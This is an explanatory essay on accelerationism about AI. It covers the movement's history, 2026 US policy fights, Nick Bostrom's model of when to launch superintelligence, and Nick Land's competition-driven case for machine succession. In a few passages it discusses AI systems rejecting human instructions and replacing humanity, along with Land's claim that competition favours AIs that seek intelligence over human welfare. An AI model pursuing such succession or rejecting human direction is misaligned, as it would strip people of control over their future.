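# Accelerationism about AI, and whether competition gives humans a reason to help a technology that could end them

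## What accelerationism about AI is and the problem it faces

Accelerationism about AI is the view that AI development should go faster, or at least that nobody should hold it back. People hold this view for different reasons. Some expect AI to bring cures, cheaper goods and higher living standards. Others see AI as the latest stage of a struggle in which the fitter or more intelligent system displaces the rest, and they want that struggle to continue. A few think AI should eventually replace humanity.

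People who describe AI progress as a contest of survival face a problem, because humans are in the contest too. If AI may win and replace them, why should humans help it by building it or letting others build it?

Jensen Huang, a leading opponent of slowing down, has asked nearly the same question. He is the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use. In October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says AI cyber incidents should not be tolerated*, he told *Fortune* that he did not know why anybody would support a technology that was going to end human civilisation. He added that people who believe AI will do so "really ought to stop working on it". Huang meant this as a rebuke to AI executives who warn about their own products, and he holds that AI is "completely in our control". But his argument applies equally to anyone who expects AI to displace humanity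 and wants to press on regardless.

### History

Accelerationism was about capitalism before it was about AI. Steven Shaviro, in *No Speed Limit* (2015), credits the word to Benjamin Noys, who used it in 2010 for a current in French philosophy of the 1960s and 1970s. Gilles Deleuze, Félix Guattari and Jean-François Lyotard, writing after the failed uprising of May 1968, took up Marx's observation that capitalism dissolves traditions and settled ways of life. In 1972, Deleuze and Guattari wrote of going further with that process instead of withdrawing from it. Shaviro defines accelerationism as the argument that "the only way out is the way through", meaning that people should push capitalism to its extreme so that something else can follow. He does not think this outcome is certain, because the tendencies Marx described come with counteracting factors that can inhibit or reverse them.

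In the 1990s Nick Land, then a lecturer in philosophy at the University of Warwick in England, and a circle around him called the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit turned this material towards computers. Land gave up the hope of a better society at the far end and wrote of capitalism and machine intelligence as one runaway process that humans do not steer. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams drew nearly the opposite lesson in their 2013 manifesto for an accelerationist politics. They wanted the left to keep the technology that capitalism had produced and to use it for ends other than profit. (Some far-right extremists also call themselves accelerationists, meaning that they want to hasten social collapse through violence; that usage has no bearing on AI.)

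Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in May 2022 with a Twitter post by an account called Beff Jezos. The following year, *Forbes* identified its owner as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google, according to Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*. Verdon and his co-founders drew partly on Land and added arguments from physics. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much of the research on AI risk. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces how the label spread from a half-joking post to the online profiles of investors and founders, including Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator. They called their shared opponents "decels", short for decelerationists.

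The e/acc founders were less hostile to safety work than their slogans suggested. Verdon and a second pseudonymous founder, Bayeslord, repeatedly said they supported alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human welfare. Bayeslord called it "reliability engineering" and thought it valuable. According to The New Atlantis, they rejected fear as the main guide to what people build.

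Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote the movement's best-known texts in 2023. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* dismissed fears of mass unemployment and extinction. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as enemies and claimed that slowing AI would cause deaths. By then the movement had lost the older theorists' aim, which Shaviro describes as exhausting capitalism to get beyond it. Andreessen wants markets and technology to keep growing together indefinitely.

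The politics of accelerationism also changed. The New Atlantis cautiously reports an informal Twitter poll in which e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right. By September 2026, Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* was grouping e/acc with a "tech right" that shares its enthusiasm but also wants American dominance over China.

### Three claims under one name

Much of the confusion in debates about accelerationism comes from treating three separate claims as one. The most familiar is that faster AI development is good for people, because the benefits of AI are large and slower development delays them. The second is that everyone should let competition run, because rivalry between firms, nations or systems selects better results than any regulator could. The third, successionism, is that AI replacing humanity could be a good outcome, which humans should accept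 or even seek.

David Sacks, a technology investor who was President Trump's chief adviser on AI until March 2026, supports building AI quickly but rejects the idea that it should succeed humans. He has fought government approval of new models, arguing that it would slow the United States "horribly". But in remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he said his biggest worry was that a company would train a superintelligence "to think of itself as a new species", free to reject human instructions, and he thought this was "a recipe for Frankenstein".

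Wanting technology to advance quickly is also different from wanting competition. Srnicek and Williams wanted technology to advance without leaving its direction to the market, and a government that heavily funded a single national laboratory would be doing something similar. Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece, praises the president as "the tech accelerationist" largely because a coordinated slowdown would freeze the market around two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. That complaint is about monopoly, and it would still apply even if an open market moved more slowly than a duopoly.

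A successionist need not want AI developed quickly. Someone who thinks only a well-made successor would be worth having might prefer that one careful builder spend several decades on it.

The opening question is hardest to answer for people who say the competition itself is the reason to help AI. Those who claim only that speed benefits people can reply that AI is a tool, not a rival, and the remaining dispute is about the facts of the risk. Successionists can also reply, but their answer depends on the successor's worth rather than on its having won.

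### Natural selection, fitness and risk

Talk of competition in this debate borrows from biology. In natural selection, variants that copy themselves more become more common, whether or not anyone intends or approves of it. This requires that individuals differ, that offspring inherit the differences, and that the differences affect how many copies each variant leaves. Suppose one bacterium in a hundred carries a mutation that gives it 10 per cent more descendants per generation than the others. The ratio of mutants to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so the mutants become the majority in the forty-ninth generation.

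Fitness is a variant's rate of copying or survival in a given environment. The mutation might be useless or harmful in another environment, and the same bacteria would then be less fit without having changed. Fitness also does not measure moral worth. A strain of influenza that spreads faster than its competitors is fitter than they are, but that is not a reason to welcome it. In arguments about AI, the variants might be models, companies or countries, and people dispute whether any of these copies itself in the way the theory requires.

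Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every mental task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Under this definition, a future in which AI systems kept some humans alive but left them no say in anything would also count as an existential catastrophe.

### Building and standing aside

People can contribute to a disaster by helping to cause it or by failing to prevent it. An engineer who trains a dangerous AI system, an investor who funds it and a manufacturer who supplies its chips all help to cause the disaster. A legislator who could have voted for a safety rule but did not, or a citizen who never raised the matter, fails to prevent it. Many moral philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Others, especially consequentialists, think that only the result matters.

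Building a rival and standing aside also call for different reasons. Building takes money and effort, so a builder normally has some positive purpose, and one can ask whether competition supplies it. A person may stand aside without such a purpose, because resistance looks useless or too demanding, or because the danger looks unreal. An argument against building a rival therefore might not weaken the case for standing aside.

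Some conduct fits neither description neatly. A donor who pays to defeat the sponsor of a safety law doesn't build AI, but he does remove an obstacle to it. A good deal of organised accelerationism in 2026 consists of removing such obstacles, and philosophers disagree about whether that counts as doing or allowing.

### Who holds the view in late 2026, and what they ask for

The largest organisation is Leading the Future, a network of political committees that began work in August 2025. Its main donors are Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that it mainly calls for one federal framework for AI in place of separate state rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts its funds at $125 million.

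The network's best-known opponent was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, his bill required AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue to publish security protocols, report serious incidents to the state's attorney general, and make sure that their models created no unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion. The network claimed in an advertisement that Bores would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. In its advertisement for a Republican in Texas, it talked about beating China and did not mention AI, so the accelerationists' donors made no appeal to evolution, at least to voters.

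Sacks has kept much of his influence since leaving the White House. He co-chairs the president's science council, on which Andreessen also sits. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) says Sacks helped build the administration's policy on the premise that the US should move fast, clear away regulation, and treat China, rather than catastrophe, as the overriding threat. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called in September for pacing, meaning deliberate limits on how fast the most capable systems advance, he told them to slow down by themselves and stop asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI companies held accountable through product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product does. Unlike an approval regime, which would act before release, liability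 acts after the damage, so it is of little use if the damage is extinction.

Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026 and returned on November 23 (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). He wants the United States to move "as fast as we can". He adds that speed is no excuse for unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). On regulation, he would rely on existing laws and add new ones only where there is a clear gap (Whiteside, *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation*). He puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0 per cent (Hong, 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*). But in London in October he called the technology "potentially dangerous" and said that American and Chinese companies must work together on safety (Asianet Newsable, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Says US 'Absolutely Must' Work With China*). These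 last two positions are compatible if the dangers he has in mind fall well short of ending humanity.

President Trump uses stronger language. In September, in posts quoted in Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*, he called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and argued that restrictions would please only China. His actions have been more mixed. He revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight on taking office in 2025, and in 2026 he weakened a plan for 90-day reviews of new models after Sacks and industry leaders objected. But his administration also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's advanced models, as The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) notes. At the end of September he gathered the heads of the main AI companies to sign an accord on internal controls and voluntary outside audits. In October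 he put Jay Clayton in charge of AI policy as head of a new task force, an appointment that thezvi greeted with relief in *AI #189*, a newsletter much concerned with AI risk.

None of these men asks humans to make way for AI. Sacks, Huang and Trump deny or play down the danger, and the competition they describe is between the United States and China. A country's reason to get ahead of a rival is not by itself a reason for humans to help AI surpass humanity, although both may support the same policy.

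The midterm elections of November 2026 went badly for their side. Democrats won Congress, and two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, but this proves little because many of them were running in safe seats. The network spent $8 million helping to defeat Bores in a June primary, but it lost an expensive Senate race in South Carolina. Brockman had already backed out of a further $25 million gift in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which cites the *New York Times*.

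Democrats plan a series of AI bills for January, including one proposal to have independent experts test leading models against safety standards. In a November 7 podcast quoted in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), Sacks said a major legislative push was "100%" certain. He expects it to lead to a federal department that must approve every frontier model, and he fears the department would use that power for censorship. Leading the Future intends to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

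## The argument that delay costs lives

The humanist case for speed is that people are dying now of things a better AI could cure. Andreessen put it more harshly than most in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, where he wrote that letting people die by blocking the creation of an AI that could have saved them was "a form of murder".

The argument does not depend on calling delay murder. Someone who thinks that withholding a cure is less bad than killing can still count the resulting deaths as a reason against delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, most of them from disease and old age. An AI that far outdid human biologists might find treatments for much of this, and if it arrived a year late, some people would die who would otherwise have been cured. Nobody would know who they were, so no family would blame a legislator for slowing AI down, and ordinary politics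 probably gives these deaths too little weight.

For anyone who takes the danger of extinction seriously, how fast to develop AI depends on how large that danger is and how quickly it falls with time, as well as on how many people die during a delay. About 8.2 billion people are alive. If an extra year of safety work lowers the chance that AI kills everybody by one percentage point, it saves 82 million lives on average, which is more than the number who die in a year from all causes. Andreessen could ignore this calculation because he dismisses the danger of extinction.

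The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) persuaded many people to worry about AI, has tried to weigh the deaths that delay would allow against the risk from AI itself. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he grants that AI could kill everyone but concludes that people alive today may do best if somebody builds it fairly soon. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient, but the disease will kill him if he refuses. Bostrom objects to the common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe.

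This argument is an answer to Huang's question that does not depend on denying the risk. People might support a technology that could end human civilisation because it is also their best chance of living past the next few decades.

### Now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he supposes, people alive today have 40 more years to live on average. (Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide, and the median person is a little over 30.) With it, medicine might hold everybody's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 per cent. Someone who faced that chance every year would live another 1,400 years on average. Against this, the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

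(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch. When the death rate is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. The weights q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. If they are equal, the limit is 97 per cent again. If a year of life after the launch is twice as good as one before, the limit rises to 98.6 per cent.

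This result depends almost entirely on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. If it brought better drugs and two extra years of life, the limit would be just under 5 per cent. So accelerationists can rely on Bostrom's conclusion only if they think superintelligence would more or less abolish ageing, rather than deliver ordinary medical progress.

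### How long to wait

In practice, builders could also wait while researchers make the system safer. In his next model, Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year and calculates which launch date gives people alive today the most expected years of life.

Waiting one more year has a benefit and a cost. The benefit is that the launch becomes somewhat less likely to kill everyone. The cost is that each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying during the year and missing the launch, which matters only if the launch would have gone well. The best date comes when the two balance:

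t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

In this formula, t* is the best number of years to wait and p₀ is the risk of launching today. If safety work cuts the risk by a fraction g each year, the equivalent continuous rate of improvement is r = −ln(1 − g). When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

If the risk today is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its remaining level each year, r is about 0.105, the expression in brackets is about 1.07, and the best wait is eight months. If the risk today is 50 per cent and falls at the same rate, the best wait is 9.4 years. The table gives some of Bostrom's other results.

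| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today: 5% | Risk today: 20% | Risk today: 50% | Risk today: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, the best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate or slow pace. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough. If it hardly improves, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls, so launching at once is best even at a 50 per cent risk. With no safety progress, immediate launch is still best at a 95 per cent risk, and never launching becomes best only at 99 per cent.

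The formula also implies that, whenever any delay is worthwhile, the risk on launch day is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), regardless of the initial risk. If risk falls by 10 per cent a year, this is about 19 per cent. A builder who starts at 50 per cent should therefore wait nine years and then launch with nearly a one in five chance of killing everybody.

Bostrom's model seems to overstate how many people would die during the first several years of delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, so 2.5 per cent of the people alive would die in the first year. The real figure, from 170,000 deaths a day, is about 0.76 per cent, because most people are young enough that they will face most of their risk later. With this lower rate, the risk below which waiting is no longer worthwhile falls from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. That threshold would rise again as the present population aged.

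Bostrom then changes the assumptions about what people value. Some people care less about the distant future just because it is distant, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3 per cent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year now. Discounting lengthens the waits. For a risk of 50 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the best date moves from now to 29 years away. The 97 per cent limit in the now-or-never condition holds only for someone who cares about the thirteenth century of their life as much as about next year. Adding 3 percentage points to both death rates lowers that limit to about 44 per cent.

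A better quality of life after the launch shortens the best wait. If life becomes twice as good, with the same discount rate, the best wait for a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year drops from 11.3 years to 6.7. But even if life after the launch were infinitely good, waiting would be worthwhile if it made people more likely to reach that life. On these figures, nobody should launch immediately at a risk above about 34 per cent, however good life would be afterwards.

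Bostrom's last adjustment accounts for caution. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, so he counts each extra year as worth slightly less than the one before. This raises the 6.7 years to 8.4, and the risk at launch is still about 21 per cent. He bases how quickly the value of extra years declines on health economics studies of choices about ordinary lifespans, which may not apply to a bet on fourteen centuries of life.

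### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The models so far treat every year of safety work alike, which Bostrom doubts is realistic. Before anyone has built AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he uses here more or less interchangeably with superintelligence), researchers have to study weaker systems and guess. Once it exists, they can run the actual system in confinement, look for ways it might fail, and use it to help with the safety work. He therefore expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

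In his main scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first three or four months after AGI becomes possible, then at 25 per cent a year for one year, and more slowly after that. If AGI is five years away, and the risk is 50 per cent today and falls by 5 per cent a year in the meantime, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives, until both periods of faster decline have ended, and then launch.

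If the decision-maker can also speed up the approach, the best plan in this scenario is to skip the five years, get AGI at once, and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" means hurrying towards AGI, then being ready to stop before deploying it widely. Multiplying out his rates gives a risk at launch of about 26 per cent for the hurried plan, against 20 per cent for the unhurried one. In the model, the benefit of launching five years earlier outweighs the extra 6 points of risk.

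The burst of safety progress is an assumption of the model, and without it the case for hurrying is much weaker. The second half of the slogan is also harder to achieve than the first. Companies are already racing to AGI without encouragement, but a pause at the end needs either a developer with a comfortable lead or an agreement among rivals. Bostrom says that nobody knows who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months, so a pause of 1.3 years would outlast it. In the example above, developers who hurried and then could not pause would launch at a 50 per cent risk, compared with 39 per cent if they had taken the full five years and launched without a pause. The case for hurrying therefore depends on being fairly confident that a pause will be possible.

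Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might both suspend their large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. He likes broader measures less. A pause that comes too early could use up the public's patience before the dangerous moment. A ban might drive work underground or into military programmes, or leave so much unused computing power that progress would jump when the ban ended. It might also become permanent, in which case everyone now alive would die at the usual age. He offers no probabilities for these outcomes and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

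He also considers builders who can test a system before launching it. The best launch date then depends on the results. The builders should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Testing helps only if they are willing to wait when the results are bad.

Bostrom's argument is also weaker if doctors can find an effective treatment for ageing without superintelligence. Fewer people would then die during a delay, and he says it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years' time. Readers who commented on the paper online complained that he works out how such a treatment would affect the timing but never estimates how likely it is. He replied that longevity research has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. That possibility gives some support to people who want to advance medical AI while holding back general AI.

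### Counting people who do not exist yet

All these results depend on a person-affecting view, which counts only what happens to people who exist or will exist anyway. An impersonal view also counts the lives of people who may never be born. The two views differ most over extinction. On a person-affecting view, extinction means that 8 billion people die earlier than they would have. On an impersonal view, it also means the loss of everyone who could have come after them, though successionists think AI could make up for their absence.

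Bostrom gave nearly the opposite advice when he took the impersonal view. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he argued that humanity's future could last billions of years, so even a very long delay would lose only a small part of it, while extinction would lose everything. He concluded that cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

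The timing models show the same reversal when they use the yearly risk of human extinction instead of the death rate of individuals. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) assumes that each year of waiting exposes humanity to war, engineered diseases and other threats that a superintelligence might remove, while launching adds one large risk from AI. Suppose the other threats carry a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and the AI risk is 50 per cent today and falls by a tenth each year. Humanity should then wait about 38 years, until the AI risk is below 1 per cent. For the same AI risk, Bostrom's model for existing people gave a wait of nine years, with a launch when the risk had fallen to 19 per cent.

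Binder was nevertheless surprised at how easily risks of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity as a whole. He also worried that people who mainly valued their own survival would accept much larger risks. Bostrom's paper, five years later, supports that worry.

An impersonal view does not always favour delay. As *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* points out, delay tends to lower the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with everything else that could destroy humanity, and to raise it if not. In a 2020 model that he later developed with Philip Trammell, Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a reason for haste that does not depend on anyone's lifespan. Humanity may be rich enough to build doomsday weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could then improve its long-run chances of survival by getting it through this stage sooner, even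 if the danger rose for a while.

The economist Charles Jones has studied the same trade-off. In a 2016 paper, he noted that extra consumption matters less to people as they grow richer, while extra years of life matter as much as ever, so a rich society may sensibly give up some growth for safety. In his 2024 model, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the tolerable risk is much higher if AI also lengthens lives than if it only makes people richer.

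### A risk to everyone for the gain of some

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that x could equally be the expected share of humanity that dies, rather than the chance that everyone dies. A commenter pointed out that the now-or-never model would then justify a scheme that killed 97 per cent of people for certain and gave the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each, since the average of 42 years is more than 40. Nearly everybody would call this scheme monstrous. Yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could have children. The commenter argued that anyone who rejects the scheme should therefore reject the gamble too.

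Bostrom answered that the simple model identifies the level of risk at which life expectancy stops rising, not the level that is acceptable. His later models, he said, account for more of what matters. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match. A lottery would also leave people with very unequal lives, while everyone would share the same fate in the gamble on technology.

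The point about inequality is fair, but the rest of the answer raises difficulties for him. The later models keep the same structure but lead to a launch at a lower risk. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the launch comes when it is about 32 per cent. "Allowing technology to progress" also describes a bystander better than it describes the company that launches superintelligence. If some acts are wrong even when they raise average life expectancy, the calculation can show only that people would live longer on average, not that the launch is permissible.

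Bostrom also accepts that people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He regards this as a further reason for speed if society gives extra weight to those who are worst off. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, concludes more cynically that Western politics is something of a gerontocracy and that elderly leaders will have a personal incentive to rush.

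### What people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that the paper misjudges what people want. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, let alone 20 or 95 per cent, for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he expects that person to think the question mad. People care about their children's future and about the world carrying on after them, which a count of their own remaining years leaves out. The LessWrong summary makes the same complaint and adds that some outcomes, such as permanent rule by one's worst enemies, could be worse than extinction.

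Bostrom discusses concern for others, though only among people now living. Grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake and the young may want haste for their parents' sake, but he thinks the two roughly cancel. He also considers the opinion that 70 years or so make a full life and that more would add little. If that were right, the best dates would be significantly later. He rejects it because people associate old age with pain and loneliness, which superintelligence is supposed to remove. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, most of whom would give up no more than a month of their remaining year for excellent health.

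That study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it is not evidence of whether they would risk everyone else's lives to do so.

The evidence on how much people care about the distant future is mixed. A reader who defended Bostrom pointed to falling birth rates, and Bostrom himself pointed to the debts that governments leave to later generations. Both suggest that most people care mainly about themselves and those close to them. His critics pointed to climate policy and to rules that require nuclear waste to stay sealed for centuries. None of this settles much, since a person can do little for his descendants and still be appalled at the thought that there might be none. That weaker feeling is enough to undermine the calculation, because the person-affecting view gives the survival of humanity no weight of its own.

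Bostrom told his critics that he regards the person-affecting view as one part of a sensible moral outlook, not the whole truth, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He noted that his earlier papers had done this for the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments behave. Häggström had expected a defence like this and calls it a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives him some grounds for this. In the version on Bostrom's website, "it becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. The version he posted for discussion has "plausible" instead of "clear", which suits the paper's models better.

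Häggström was especially worried that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would take the paper as encouragement. By September 2026 Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down, so this fear looks exaggerated.

### Consent

The comparison with surgery leaves out consent, and no choice of numbers can fix that. A heart patient decides for himself whether to risk an operation, but a company that launches superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first, though he does not require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. He finds it shocking that Bostrom never raises the matter in his paper.

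An accelerationist can reply that nobody consented to the present state of affairs either. A woman with incurable cancer did not agree to a pause, and a healthy majority that votes for one is deciding about her life. Launching and waiting both affect people who would have chosen otherwise, so consent cannot mean that each person gets a veto. But Häggström asks only that the people who bear the risk have some say in it, and as things stand a few companies could decide for them. The woman's position also differs somewhat from that of someone killed by a failed launch, because her disease is not the result of something other people chose to do.

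Polls are a poor substitute for consent, but they give some idea of whether people would give it. In November's exit poll, two-thirds of American voters expected AI to do more harm than good, and it is hard to imagine them agreeing to a one in five chance of extinction. They might answer differently if they were also offered a cure for ageing, but a general question about harm doesn't test that. Americans are also only about 4 per cent of the people whose agreement Häggström wants.

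## The argument from competition and natural selection

According to the argument from competition, rivalry among firms, machines and ideas works like natural selection and multiplies whatever is fitter or more intelligent, so people should help the process along, or at least stay out of its way. Andreessen and Bostrom want AI soon because they expect it to benefit people, but this argument does not depend on that expectation. Nick Land wrote the bleakest version, and Silicon Valley took up a later one by Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind e/acc.

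### Nick Land's runaway process

Land (2017), in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, treats capitalism as positive feedback, a process that amplifies change. For example, when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the sound grows to a howl. Negative feedback counteracts change, as when a thermostat cuts the heating because a room is too warm. In Land's account, commerce pays for better machines, the machines produce more to sell, and the proceeds pay for better machines again. He thinks this circuit has no purpose except to grow, and he calls mankind "its temporary host, not its master".

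Land had been writing this way since the 1990s. In "Meltdown" (1995) he imagined a "technocapital singularity" capturing the Earth, as markets began to produce intelligence and governments tried to control them. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," he wrote there. "Teleoplexy" (2014) explains more clearly why he attributes intelligence to an economy. People first make tools for their own purposes, but under capitalism improving the tools becomes a purpose in itself. A mill owner may care only about his family, yet he has to keep buying better looms or lose his business to owners who do. Investors use prices to judge what will be profitable, so resources keep flowing to whatever enlarges the economy. Land counts this process as intelligence, whether or not any part of it is conscious. In his account, AI continues the same process with fewer people involved.

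Land makes the Darwinian part of the argument most clearly in "Hell-Baked", a 2015 blog post. He embraces social Darwinism, which extends natural selection to human society, and concludes that "everything of value has been built in Hell". Animals have good eyes because, over hundreds of millions of years, those with worse eyes died early or left fewer young. Land thinks only selection can produce order of this kind, and that any let-up in the killing undoes that order, in institutions and cultures as much as in species.

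Biologists would accept part of Land's argument. Selection does explain complex adaptations, and species can lose abilities that selection no longer maintains, as cave fish have lost their eyes. But an engineer can design a sound bridge without first building many that collapse. Land could answer that her brain and textbooks are themselves products of past trial and error. That is true, but they now let her make her mistakes on paper, which the philosopher Karl Popper described as letting our theories die in our stead. Further progress therefore does not require the destruction of the less fit.

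*Book review* (jessicata, 2024) recommends Land's blog, Xenosystems, as the best place to start reading him. On the blog, Land also argued that competition determines what goal an advanced AI would have. A machine that devotes all its intelligence to becoming more intelligent will outcompete one that uses some of it for anything else, such as human welfare. This argument assumes that the competition never ends. A machine with another goal might get far enough ahead to secure a lasting monopoly and then use its resources for that goal. It need not fall behind before then, since becoming more intelligent first is a sensible plan for almost any long-term goal.

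Land gives humans no special standing. According to Prospect's *Nick Land the alt writer*, he loathed talk of human rights and human values and set out to debunk the idea of a shared humanity behind such talk. He later became a leading writer of the anti-democratic "neo-reactionary" right. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* reports that he sees modern politics as a constant transfer of resources from productive people to unproductive ones. This fits his view that mercy causes decay, but someone could accept his account of feedback and reject his politics.

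Land is more confident about what unrestrained competition would achieve than the evidence justifies. He wrote in *The Thirst for Annihilation* (1992) that capitalism had never existed as an achieved system, because political intervention had always restrained "the more nihilistic potentialities of competition" (quoted in roselyddon's *notes towards an accelerationist theology*). If so, all the growth he admires happened under restraint, and nobody has seen what would happen without that restraint.

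Alex Williams, who co-wrote the 2013 manifesto for a left-wing accelerationism, objected that year in e-flux that capital by itself does not deliver the innovation Land expected. In 2017 Land dismissed left-accelerationism because, he argued, anything able to keep accelerating society must by its nature be capital. By that definition, a state laboratory that sped up technology would also be capital, so no evidence could count against his claim. The philosopher Reza Negarestani makes a related complaint in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (Triple Ampersand, 2025), where he refuses to be polite to a position that "immunizes itself against reasons".

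### What today's movement changed

Vincent Lê, a philosopher who has written a book on Land, argues in *The no-human future* (2026) that white supremacists and technology investors have misunderstood accelerationism. In his reading, Land changed sides but always had the same aim, to attack human narcissism, the habit of treating reality as if it revolved around human beliefs and values. Around 1988 Land hoped that a revolt against capitalism would do this. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism itself would do it better, because the artificial superintelligence it was likely to produce would show how limited human intelligence is. In a passage quoted by Science and Culture, Lê writes that Land finds joy in the prospect of a future without humans, and that all people can contribute to it is "to simply get out of the way".

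Andreessen hopes for the opposite from the same machine. In lines Lê quotes from *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen writes that it "works for us" and may be "the most pro-human thing there is". Verdon's position is somewhere between Land's and Andreessen's. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) observes that e/acc is less explicit than Land about replacing humans. In a July 2026 interview on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Verdon called himself Landian in the sense that he considers capitalism "literally equivalent to an artificial intelligence algorithm".

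Verdon expects markets to keep humans and machines cooperating. He told Hsu that trade turns self-interest into a kind of altruism, because each side gains by being useful to the other, and he hopes for a symbiosis. Land expects markets to leave humans behind. Markets now serve people largely because people have labour to sell and money to spend. If machines did most of the work and controlled most of the money, they would have much less reason to trade with humans, and Land's prediction would look more plausible than Verdon's.

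One can also share Land's low opinion of human self-importance without wanting more capitalism. In an earlier article, Lê describes how Ray Brassier, who co-edited Land's collected writings, kept the idea that death should humble human thought but drew it from cosmology, since the solar system will eventually die whatever anyone does about markets.

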